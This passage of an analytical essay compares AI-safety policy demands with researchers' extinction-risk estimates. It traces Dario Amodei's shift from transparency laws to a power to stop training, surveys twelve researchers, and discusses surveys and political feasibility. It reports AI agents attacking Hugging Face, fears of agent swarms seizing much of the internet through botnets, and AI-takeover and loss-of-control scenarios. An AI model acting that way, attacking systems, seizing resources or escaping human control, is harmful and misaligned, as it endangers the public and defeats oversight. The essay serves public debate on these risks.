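Amodei gave his reasons a year later in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, where requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95 percent of the effort. For the same reason, he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported. He thought disclosure would provide the evidence for a better law.

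He also gives a political reason. Most policymakers saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology and would not consider much more. He writes that transparency laws, export controls on chips and the collection of data about jobs "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible."

If the dangers were too unclear to regulate, a stricter law in 2025 would have been a mistake, but if politics was the obstacle, it would have been right but politically unachievable. Amodei did not make clear in his public statements at the time how much weight he gave each reason. Ryan Greenblatt complained about this in January 2026, in remarks that Bensinger quotes. He wished Amodei would separate what a reasonable government should do from what should happen given limited political will, and guessed that Amodei would support very strong action if the will existed.

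The plan to gather evidence first also fits badly with Amodei's forecasts. In the New York Times article, he said AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*. That meant by June 2027. California's first yearly summary of incidents is due that year, so Congress would have had almost no time to turn that evidence into a stronger law.

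In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words. He warned that powerful AI could be two years away and that AI might seize power, help autocrats repress their people or enable individuals to make biological weapons. Semafor reports that his proposed remedies included research on safe AI, transparency rules and controls on chip exports to China. Of these, only the export controls could keep anyone from building a model, and they would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors but not Anthropic.

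### From disclosure to a power to stop training

Amodei changed his position in June 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models posed serious risks to cybersecurity. He wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency" and compared advanced AI to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. He proposed that independent experts test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model or have it withdrawn.

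This was a much stronger demand, though still weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An aircraft cannot fly until its maker has shown that it is safe. Under Anthropic's proposal, the government could block a model if it determined, after outside testing, that the risks were unacceptable. If the tests were inconclusive, the FAA would refuse the aircraft, but the government might have no grounds to block the model. The proposal also let the government block only a model's release, not its training or internal use.

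Amodei added that AI might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures, but he did not want to get ahead of the evidence. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for a slowdown.

His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without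 waiting for its rivals.

In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now argues that today's models are far more informative and that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. By Bostrom's figures, if the risk of extinction is 25 percent, a two-year delay would raise life expectancy if it lowered that risk by at least four percentage points. If Amodei is right about the research, his slowdown would easily meet that threshold.

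On 30 November 2026 he published a second part with five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Authorities could stop a model's training, internal use or release if the model posed an unacceptable risk to society, or if its safeguards fell short of the standard for its abilities. The law would require outside evaluators to work inside the companies. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and regulators could extend the wait.

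The authorities would so have most of a licensing agency's powers, including the power to act during training, which the June proposal lacked. But Amodei gives no figure for an unacceptable risk, so a regulator could apply the rule strictly or leniently.

The waiting period would slow progress less than it might seem. Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every six months and makes no progress at all while it waits. A 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to nine months and cut the pace by a third. In practice the company's researchers and older models would keep working, so the effect would be smaller. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even with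 the full one-third cut, Anthropic would be moving about a third faster than a year earlier. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI makes a similar criticism in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, saying nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes developers can build it safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says people can change the odds of disaster and, with the right choices, make the risks very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds.

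That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats p(doom) as fixed, but it also strengthens the case for strict rules. If good choices could lower a 25 percent risk to 1 percent, a law that made every developer choose well would cut the risk by 24 percentage points, nearly three times as much as the licensing scheme in the earlier invented example. Amodei himself writes that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

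### What other people at the companies have said

Many of Amodei's colleagues and competitors had already raised the idea of a slowdown. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and regulatory "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks. A copy of that day's list has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Willison gives a later total of 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

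The signatories asked for the means to slow AI if that became necessary, such as ways to check whether companies in other countries were keeping to an agreement. They did not ask for a slowdown, a licence or a ban. Someone could sign whether they put p(doom) at 1 percent or 50 percent. The tools would reduce the risk only once a government used them, but they could make governments more likely to act in time after a warning. Acting in time was the weakest step in the earlier example of a transparency rule.

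Two Anthropic researchers spoke more bluntly in September. Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* reports that he put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. Spread evenly over the decade, that risk is more than a million times Russell's limit.

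Both statements were public warnings that didn't propose a law, but they had political effects. Sanders responded by calling on senators to meet, and Hinton's briefing in Congress followed about a week later. Christiano backed the warning and said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

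### What the companies did

Anthropic once promised to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Bensinger accuses the company of lying to the public by presenting the earlier promise as binding.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped alone, a less careful company might build the most dangerous systems first, and the pause might not make anyone safer. But this argument also supports a law that stops every company at once, and Amodei did not ask for one until June. For about four months, Anthropic promised to pause only if it was well ahead, and its chief executive publicly supported laws that could not make anyone pause.

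SB 53 would not have prevented the change, because it holds companies only to the frameworks they write themselves. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the law. He takes this as a sign that companies may give regulators one document and work from another.

The companies did stop some work that summer. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both resumed after adding safeguards. The pauses show that a company can stop when it sees a danger in its own systems, but each company decided for itself when it was safe to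 resume. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, Axios reports.

In November Anthropic went further than its February policy required. It postponed the main training of its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted this and that he would extend the delay if progress was too slow. Mynavi News reported that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. Anthropic also began a trial that bars a newly trained frontier model for 14 days from helping with research on more capable successors, which is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants Congress to impose.

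Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day he announced the delay, so investors did not seem to mind it. But in the same essay he said that Anthropic was using Claude to replace software it had bought from other companies, and the shares of several software makers fell. Anthropic's shares may have risen because of that news, so the rise does not prove that the delay did the company no harm.

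### Is he too close to the business?

Some of Amodei's critics believe that Anthropic's commercial interests keep his demands too mild. Others think he exaggerates the danger to promote his products or to get rules that would hurt his competitors.

The first group can cite Anthropic's lobbying. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research organisation LawAI, called Amodei's November essay "very good" but said the company must "be judged on the basis of its actions". By his account, Anthropic has supported exactly one federal bill, a draft from October 2026. Common Dreams describes it as an industry draft that would override certain state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic threat. In his essay, Amodei takes nearly the opposite position, that federal law should set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. Bullock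 thinks the company's explanation is that it supported the bill by mistake, which he does not find plausible.

Money could affect a company's demands without anyone lying. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, the largest such sale on record. A ban on superintelligence would probably make those shares worth much less, while a transparency rule would hardly affect them. Before the sale, Anthropic repeatedly told investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). An executive in this position may sincerely find the arguments for mild rules more convincing than an outsider would.

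Bensinger also complains of a lack of candour. He contrasts the frank remarks Amodei sometimes makes in interviews with his language to lawmakers, such as his reference to the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks". Amodei used that phrase, even though he expects extremely powerful AI within a few years, in his written testimony for the July 2023 Senate hearing where Bengio and Russell also testified. But at that hearing Amodei also said that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, a stronger demand than the transparency laws he supported two years later.

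The opposite charge is that Anthropic gains from frightening people. Saying a product might destroy the world implies that it is very powerful, and Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers dismissed the September essay as a marketing ploy before the share sale. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that only large companies can afford the lawyers such rules require, and that those companies would write the rules and "close the club behind them". He also says Amodei ignores the danger of giving officials so much power.

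Hype is a weak explanation for the warning itself. Amodei was writing about AI safety five years before he had a company to promote. Hinton and Bengio, who do not sell AI models, give similar estimates, and Coxon resigned before his equity in Anthropic had vested, according to NDTV. A company could still profit from a true warning.

Le Pogam's complaint about the rules is stronger in principle than in this case. The November principles apply to companies at or near the frontier, so they probably wouldn't cover a small video company. A newcomer that could afford to train a frontier model could probably also afford the tests. In June, Amodei had also proposed limiting the power to block models to four specific dangers, with protections against political favouritism. But a company that helps to write a law can choose requirements it already meets. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI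 Futures Project fear a version of this, in which companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Such a law could shut out newcomers without making the leading companies safer.

### The case for staying at the frontier

Amodei answers that a careful company can do more good by building AI than by refusing to. Several companies and countries can build it, so Anthropic would not stop the technology by withdrawing. If it stays, it can develop safety methods that others copy and show that a company can act responsibly and still succeed commercially. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times.

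He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Nobody has measured the numbers that determine whether the benefit outweighs this harm. Suppose the risk is 25 percent, each year of safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk, and competition from Anthropic brings superintelligence forward by one year. Losing that year of research would leave the risk at 25 percent instead of 20. Anthropic's good example would then have to lower the risk by more than five percentage points for the world to be safer with the company than without it.

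Mowshowitz thinks the exchange is bad because even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate and the company could set an example from second place. Amodei accepts that this is possible to some extent. A company that accepts the argument for staying at the frontier also doesn't have to limit itself to mild demands. It can keep competing under the present rules while asking governments to stop everyone, just as a factory owner can support a pollution limit that he would not adopt alone.

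### Evidence that could settle it

The explanations lead to different predictions, some of which people can check within months.

| Test | If profit keeps his demands mild | If the warnings are hype or a bid for favourable rules | If he means what he writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress considers a strict bill based on the five principles | Anthropic opposes or weakens it | Anthropic seeks terms that mainly burden its rivals | Anthropic spends money to get it passed |
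| The safety work is unfinished in January | Training starts anyway | Training starts anyway | The delay continues, even if rivals pull ahead |
| Outsiders learn what Anthropic's leaders say in private | They are more worried than in public | They are less worried than in public | They say much the same |

The last test is the best way to tell the first two explanations apart, and evaluators inside the company could help with it. METR has already interviewed Anthropic's staff, reviewed internal data and published its finding about the company's speed, which was unflattering to a company that calls for a slowdown. But Mowshowitz reports that AI companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

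Amodei could also say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it bound every relevant company and country, a question Mowshowitz takes from the writer Scott Alexander. If he said yes, his objection to a pause would be mainly about competition, and he could ask governments to negotiate one. If he said no, he would have to defend continuing to build systems that he thinks could go very badly wrong, even when no rival could overtake him.

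The first test may come in Congress, where Democrats take control in January 2027, and Amodei says that promoting his principles will be one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will still vigorously oppose strong safety laws. He suggests that someone write the bill the essay describes and ask the company to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

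## Do scientists with higher estimates make stronger demands?

Hinton, Bengio and Amodei have all put the risk at 25 percent or less. If people based their demands on their estimates, those who say 50 or 90 percent should ask for much stricter rules than these three do. The table compares twelve researchers who have publicly given an estimate of at least 10 percent, ordered by estimate. The last column includes voluntary measures by companies as well as laws. An empty cell means the person has no known request of that kind, and "doom" marks a figure that circulates without a clear definition or time period.

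| Researcher | Estimate | What it covers | Strongest demand | Mildest measure supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% (2026) | AI kills everyone within a decade | | Company promises to pause at set danger levels (2023) |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% (2024) | Extinction, within thirty years in most reports | Ban on superintelligence until two conditions are met (2025) | Outside evaluation of AI companies (2026) |
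| Yoshua Bengio | 20% (2023) | Catastrophe, including misuse by people | Halt to ever more capable AI (2026, as a reporter paraphrased him) | New York's RAISE Act (2025) |
| Dario Amodei | 25% (2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | Slowdown, and a power to stop training (2026) | Federal transparency standard (2025) |
| Paul Christiano | About 50% (2023) | Humanity ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI | Pause in frontier progress until security and alignment are ready (2026) | Voluntary company safety policies (2023) |
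| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% (2026) | Everyone dies because of superintelligence | Pause now, with a treaty for a longer one (2026) | National defences against biological and cyber attacks (2026) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70–80% (2025) | Doom | US–China agreement to slow AI (2026) | Transparency rules (2024) |
| David Krueger | 75% (undated) | Doom | An end to the race to superintelligence (2025) | Measuring how much influence people lose to AI (2025) |
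| Dan Hendrycks | Over 80% (2023) | Doom | Deterrence between states, by sabotage if necessary (2025) | California's SB 1047 (2024) |
| David Duvenaud | 85% (2025) | Doom | Limits on what AI may own and decide (2025) | Measuring how much influence people lose to AI (2025) |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% (undated) | Doom | Worldwide halt, enforced by air strikes if necessary (2023) | Six-month pause, as better than nothing (2023) |
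| Roman Yampolskiy | At least 99.9% (2024) | Extinction within a hundred years | Never build superintelligence (2024) | |

The mildest measure Hinton has backed is third-party evaluation of AI companies. Shapshak (2026), in *AI safety warnings finally heard*, reports that Hinton and more than 100 other researchers signed a letter in September 2026 calling for these evaluations and describing how to carry them out. Hubinger has been blunt about the danger but has not asked governments for any particular rule. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes him as saying that Anthropic is trying its best but does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

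### Christiano and Irving, at about 50 percent

Christiano's public requests have become much stronger since 2023. In October of that year, Patel introduced him in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* as the person leading the push for responsible scaling policies. These are voluntary promises of the kind that Anthropic later weakened. In a forum post the same month, Christiano wrote that a global, enforced pause would reduce the risk much further if the world were united behind that aim, which it was not.

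Paul Christiano warned of an imminent loss of control in September 2026, a day after joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He appealed partly to the companies themselves, hoping they would all strengthen their safety oversight, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns*.

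That month Christiano also put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), which cites the technology site Gizmodo. The one-year estimate is four million times the yearly extinction risk that Russell would allow, although losing control need not mean extinction. Christiano did not say what level of risk he would accept.

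In November he gave three public lectures in Toronto, in a series named after Hinton. He said there was a "high risk" within three years of an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them. He thought the chance would be like a coin flip if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped for much better odds, but said the risk remained "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses.

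*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents the lectures with a summary, which says we should probably slow down now. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz paraphrases a stronger version, in which developers should pause progress in frontier algorithms until their security and alignment work has caught up. Christiano doubts that a company could wait until it had built a dangerous system and then hold it back, because the system or its methods might leak or be stolen. Slowing down now would give companies time to improve their security so that they could stop later if they had to.

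A pause in algorithmic progress would cover more than a limit on training runs and, like the research ban in MIRI's draft agreement, would be hard to verify. In his last lecture, Christiano also recommended milder steps, including transparency and shared safety standards, and he sees no conflict between asking for these and asking for a pause.

Geoffrey Irving (2026) writes in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that the time to pause AI development is now. In a podcast interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he described three levels of action for governments. Any government can build defences against biological attacks, cyberattacks and AI persuasion by itself. When a company is close to training an especially dangerous model, the company could pause for a few months, move staff and computers to safety work, and use safer algorithms even if they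 are two to ten times slower. The most ambitious step is a treaty under which several countries slow or pause for longer. He wants governments to try all three and see how far they get.

Irving argues for acting now because the evidence for AI safety comes from models weaker than people. Humans can correct a model's mistakes while they can still judge its work. Once they can't, models will increasingly produce the feedback that trains their successors. Irving has seen good behaviour fail to carry over to a new kind of task. At DeepMind around 2022, he worked on a model that gave factual answers without racist remarks. When his team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horrible racist poems. He had argued about this around 2018 with Amodei, when both were at OpenAI. Amodei expected good behaviour to generalise if developers trained a model on it and made the model larger.

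Irving also thinks a pause would do little harm. Companies have only begun to learn how to use existing models, so he expects the economy would keep gaining from them for years, perhaps ten, even if all training of new models stopped. His demand depends as much on that belief as on his 50 percent estimate. Under the cost-benefit standard, someone who shares his estimate but expects a pause to cause millions of deaths by delaying new medicine could reasonably ask for a shorter one.

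### Estimates of 70 to 85 percent

The four researchers in this range have asked for very different things. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, wants the United States and China to agree to slow AI development, as in the project's *AI 2040: Plan A*. Development in that scenario is still fast. Only 8 percent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

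Dan Hendrycks's estimate is more than four times Bengio's, but his demand on developers is weaker. In 2025 he wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They expect states to deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, because a rival that detected such a project could sabotage it with a cyberattack or, at the extreme, an attack on its data centres. They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold. Under their strategy, a state could stop a rival's project by force, but they do not ask governments to ban their own companies from building frontier models.

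David Krueger and David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, worry about a different disaster. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), written with Jan Kulveit and three other researchers, they describe how people could slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, even if no AI system rebels. They discuss remedies such as measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting AI's ownership of assets and taxing the revenue it generates. Testing whether a model might escape human control would not detect this danger, because every model could pass while people as a group still lost power.

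In 2025, after the paper, Krueger founded Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns to end the race to superintelligence. That aim is stronger than anything in the paper, although his estimate is about ten percentage points below Duvenaud's.

### The case for a worldwide halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, has argued for a worldwide halt since March 2023. He declined to sign that month's pause letter because he thought it asked for too little, although he considered a six-month pause better than none. In an essay for *Time*, he called for an indefinite ban on large training runs with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted states to track the sale of AI chips, cap computing power and lower the cap over time. He also wanted them to be willing to use an air strike to destroy a data centre that broke the agreement, even at some risk of nuclear war.

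He and Nate Soares make the full argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) outlines the main steps. AI will keep improving after it reaches human level. Developers grow a neural network through training instead of designing it, so they cannot inspect its plans or choose its goals precisely. A system that can rewrite itself may not keep the goals its training was meant to give it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one.

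If all this is true, it does not matter who builds superintelligence, and a ban in one country protects nobody while another country carries on. The ban therefore has to be worldwide. The book would forbid anyone to hold more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, which is half the limit in MIRI's later draft agreement. The forum essay *Stop AI now* argues that a ban is urgent because it would take time for Washington to decide to stop, then reach an agreement with China and bring in the rest of the world.

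The weakest step in the argument for a worldwide halt is the claim that present methods will almost certainly fail. Irving, who has worked on these problems for nearly a decade, thinks the companies' combination of training, supervision and monitoring could work, though nobody has a strong argument that it will. If he is right, a halt may still be wise, but not because death is nearly certain without one.

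The air strikes attract the most criticism, but someone could support them without a high p(doom). As an invented example, suppose enforcement by force would halve the risk of extinction but bring a 5 percent chance of a nuclear war that killed half of humanity. Counting only people alive today, the expected deaths from war are 2.5 percent of humanity. Enforcement would prevent expected deaths of 47.5 percent if the extinction risk is 95 percent, and of 5 percent if the risk is 10 percent, so it would save lives on balance whenever p(doom) is above 5 percent. If enforcement removed only a tenth of the risk, p(doom) would have to be above 25 percent. Depending on such assumptions, Hinton could accept the strikes and Yudkowsky could reject them.

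Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. He wants developers to build narrow tools for particular problems and never a general superintelligence. At his level of confidence, almost any standard for deciding whether to build one would give the same answer. In Bostrom's simplest calculation, which credits AI with the largest gain in lifespan, a 99.9 percent chance of extinction would cut the average remaining life from 40 years to 1.4. At 50 percent the same calculation favours building AI, so people who put the risk at that level have to settle questions about benefits, delay and future generations that Yampolskiy can ignore.

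### Similar estimates, different demands

Hinton and Amodei gave similar estimates but supported different rules in October 2025, which suggests that their estimates did not determine their demands. Hinton, whose estimate was 10 to 20 percent, signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Amodei, who had given a figure of 25 percent five weeks earlier, did not sign, and the strongest American AI law he then supported was California's disclosure law. Amodei's broader idea of disaster may explain part of the difference, since his estimate for extinction alone could be lower than Hinton's.

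The other comparisons also show no consistent link between estimates and demands. Bengio asks for more than Hendrycks, though his estimate is a quarter of Hendrycks's. Russell says it is very difficult to give a reliable percentage, yet he proposes the strictest numerical limit. Christiano and Irving, however, both put the risk at about 50 percent and both say development should slow or pause now.

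In a simple count across the whole group, higher estimates have little connection with stronger demands. Five of the eight researchers at 50 percent or above have asked for a pause or a ban (Christiano, Irving, Krueger, Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy), as have two of the four below 50 percent (Hinton and Bengio). If the slowdowns that Kokotajlo and Amodei want also count, the totals are six of eight and three of four, or 75 percent of each group.

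The two people who put the risk of extinction above 95 percent ask for the most absolute measures, a worldwide halt backed by force and never building the technology. Near-certainty may determine what people demand, even though a rise from 20 to 80 percent does not.

This is less irrational than it sounds, because neither standard of proportion predicts that demands rise steadily with the estimate. Someone with a high p(doom) may believe that a ban would fail and so would not be worth its drawbacks. Every estimate in the table is already far over Russell's limit, so a higher one doesn't call for a stronger demand by that standard.

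### Steady estimates, changing demands

Two people may mean different things by "doom", so it helps to compare one person's statements at different dates. Hinton has given the same estimate, 10 to 20 percent, since June 2024. In that time he has asked for more safety research, a ban on superintelligence, and an agency like the one that approves medicines. If his private estimate had been rising, his requests should have become steadily stricter, but in his interviews after the ban statement he asked for less than a ban.

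Kokotajlo put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 percent in June 2024. Four months later he published transparency proposals with Dean Ball, a policy writer who was sceptical of stricter AI laws. By 2026 he was promoting an agreement between the superpowers to slow AI down, although his last published estimate was only slightly higher, at 70 to 80 percent.

Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25 percent in 2023 and at 25 percent in 2025. In 2026 he moved from calling for disclosure to calling for a power to stop training. His case is weaker evidence because he has not published a new estimate since. He attributed the change in his demands to what the models had done, which may also have raised his estimate.

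A few years ago, Irving concluded that the risk was between 10 and 90 percent and that he could not narrow it further. He later decided that the honest course was to give the middle of that range, 50 percent, according to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Ukrainian report in Russian. His published estimate therefore changed even though his opinion had not. Someone comparing his published estimates with his demands would see the new figure followed by a call for a pause, and could wrongly conclude that the first caused the second.

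Christiano is the most instructive case because his overall estimate stayed near 50 percent while he came to expect powerful AI much sooner. In 2023 he told Patel that AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the sun, had a 15 percent chance of existing by 2030 and a 40 percent chance by 2040. In November 2026, by Patel's account, he saw a one in three chance that, if nobody slowed down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. The milestones differ, but the second forecast is more urgent.

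Christiano told a Toronto audience that AI had made more progress in mathematics in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning research went the same way (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). He also cited a test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems had completed fewer than 2 percent of these jobs acceptably a year earlier and now completed about 40 percent. Infobae reports that within two months he had raised his probability of a sustained acceleration in AI research from one half to about two thirds, based on data in which he had low confidence.

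So the probability of trouble soon did influence Christiano's demand. If a 50 percent risk falls within five years instead of thirty, the yearly risk is about 13 percent instead of 2.3 percent, and a government that spends three years drafting a treaty has used more than half of the five years. A p(doom) without a date leaves out the information that seems to have changed his mind about what to ask for.

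### What twelve people cannot show

The table includes only people who put the risk at 10 percent or more, and that alone would weaken any link between estimates and demands. Similarly, height barely predicts who scores most among professional basketball players, who are all tall, though it strongly affects who becomes a professional. Concern may strongly affect whether a scientist wants regulation, even if it has little effect on which rule a worried scientist prefers. LeCun, who puts the risk below 0.01 percent, opposed SB 1047, and including a hundred researchers like him would make the link look much stronger.

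The twelve are also not independent of one another. Christiano, Amodei, Irving and Kokotajlo all worked at OpenAI, Krueger and Duvenaud wrote a paper together, and Hinton, Bengio and Krueger helped write the 2023 paper on managing AI risks. People who speak publicly about extinction tend to want something done about it, and reporters choose whom to ask. Demands can also influence estimates, because someone who has campaigned for a ban for years may find it hard to lower their estimate.

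### Surveys of the wider profession

Surveys include the sceptics that the table leaves out. Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and received 111 responses. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About two thirds of the respondents were academic researchers, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent, about ten people, worked on AI safety. The respondents rated nine statements about AI risk on a five-point scale, read a short passage and rated the statements again.

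Field asked when humanity should build AGI, which he defined as AI better at science than the best human scientists, with choices from never to as fast as possible. He did not ask about laws. The answers were closely related to views of the risk. People who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", averaging 3.4 out of 5, while those who wanted it never built averaged 1.8. Most of the safety researchers wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon".

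He interprets these patterns as two worldviews, one in which AI is a controllable tool and one in which it is an agent that people may not be able to control. If he is right, a person's worldview shapes both their view of the risk and the pace they prefer, so the probability they state need not cause the preference. This would explain why the reading passages hardly changed anyone's answers.

The less concerned respondents also knew less about safety research. Of the whole sample, 63 percent had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and their own survival. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but his data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic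 risks was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The correlation may also arise partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers.

Concern in Field's sample was often mild. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. Someone who holds both views might support more research but oppose a ban.

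The much larger AI Impacts survey of 2023 also found more support for easy measures than for difficult ones. About 70 percent of the researchers asked said society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did. But when asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35 percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one. Close to half of the respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more, so many who see a serious risk probably still do not want to slow down. The exact overlap is unknown because different people answered the different questions.

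In another large survey of AI researchers, which *Nature* reported in April 2026, few named extinction as their main worry. That is compatible with the earlier results, because a researcher can give extinction a 10 percent chance and worry more about fraud or surveillance that is already happening. But a researcher's main worry may be a better guide than their extinction estimate to what they will ask a legislator for. A researcher most worried about surveillance will probably ask for privacy rules, however likely they think extinction is.

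## Does political feasibility explain the milder demands?

Scientists' policy demands may reflect political feasibility as well as their estimates of the risk. Someone who thinks a ban is warranted may expect every government to refuse one, and so campaign for a weaker rule that can pass. Amodei gave political feasibility as one of his reasons for starting with transparency rules.

A scientist may lobby for less than they say is needed. A doctor who expects a patient to refuse to quit smoking may ask him to cut down to five cigarettes a day. Unless she also tells him that only quitting would make him safe, he may conclude that five a day is safe. Similarly, a scientist can support a disclosure law without misleading anyone, as long as they also say how far it falls short.

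A stronger rule's poor chance of passing does not by itself justify campaigning for a weaker one. The value of a campaign is roughly the increase it brings in a law's chance of passing, multiplied by the risk the law would remove. In the invented examples used earlier, a transparency rule cut the risk by 0.75 percentage points and licensing cut it by 8.4. If a year of campaigning could raise the chance of a transparency rule by 20 points, the same effort would do more good by raising the chance of licensing by just 2 points. The feasibility argument is therefore strong only if the stricter rule has almost no chance of passing, or if asking for it would ruin the milder rule's chances.

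### What SB 1047 would have required

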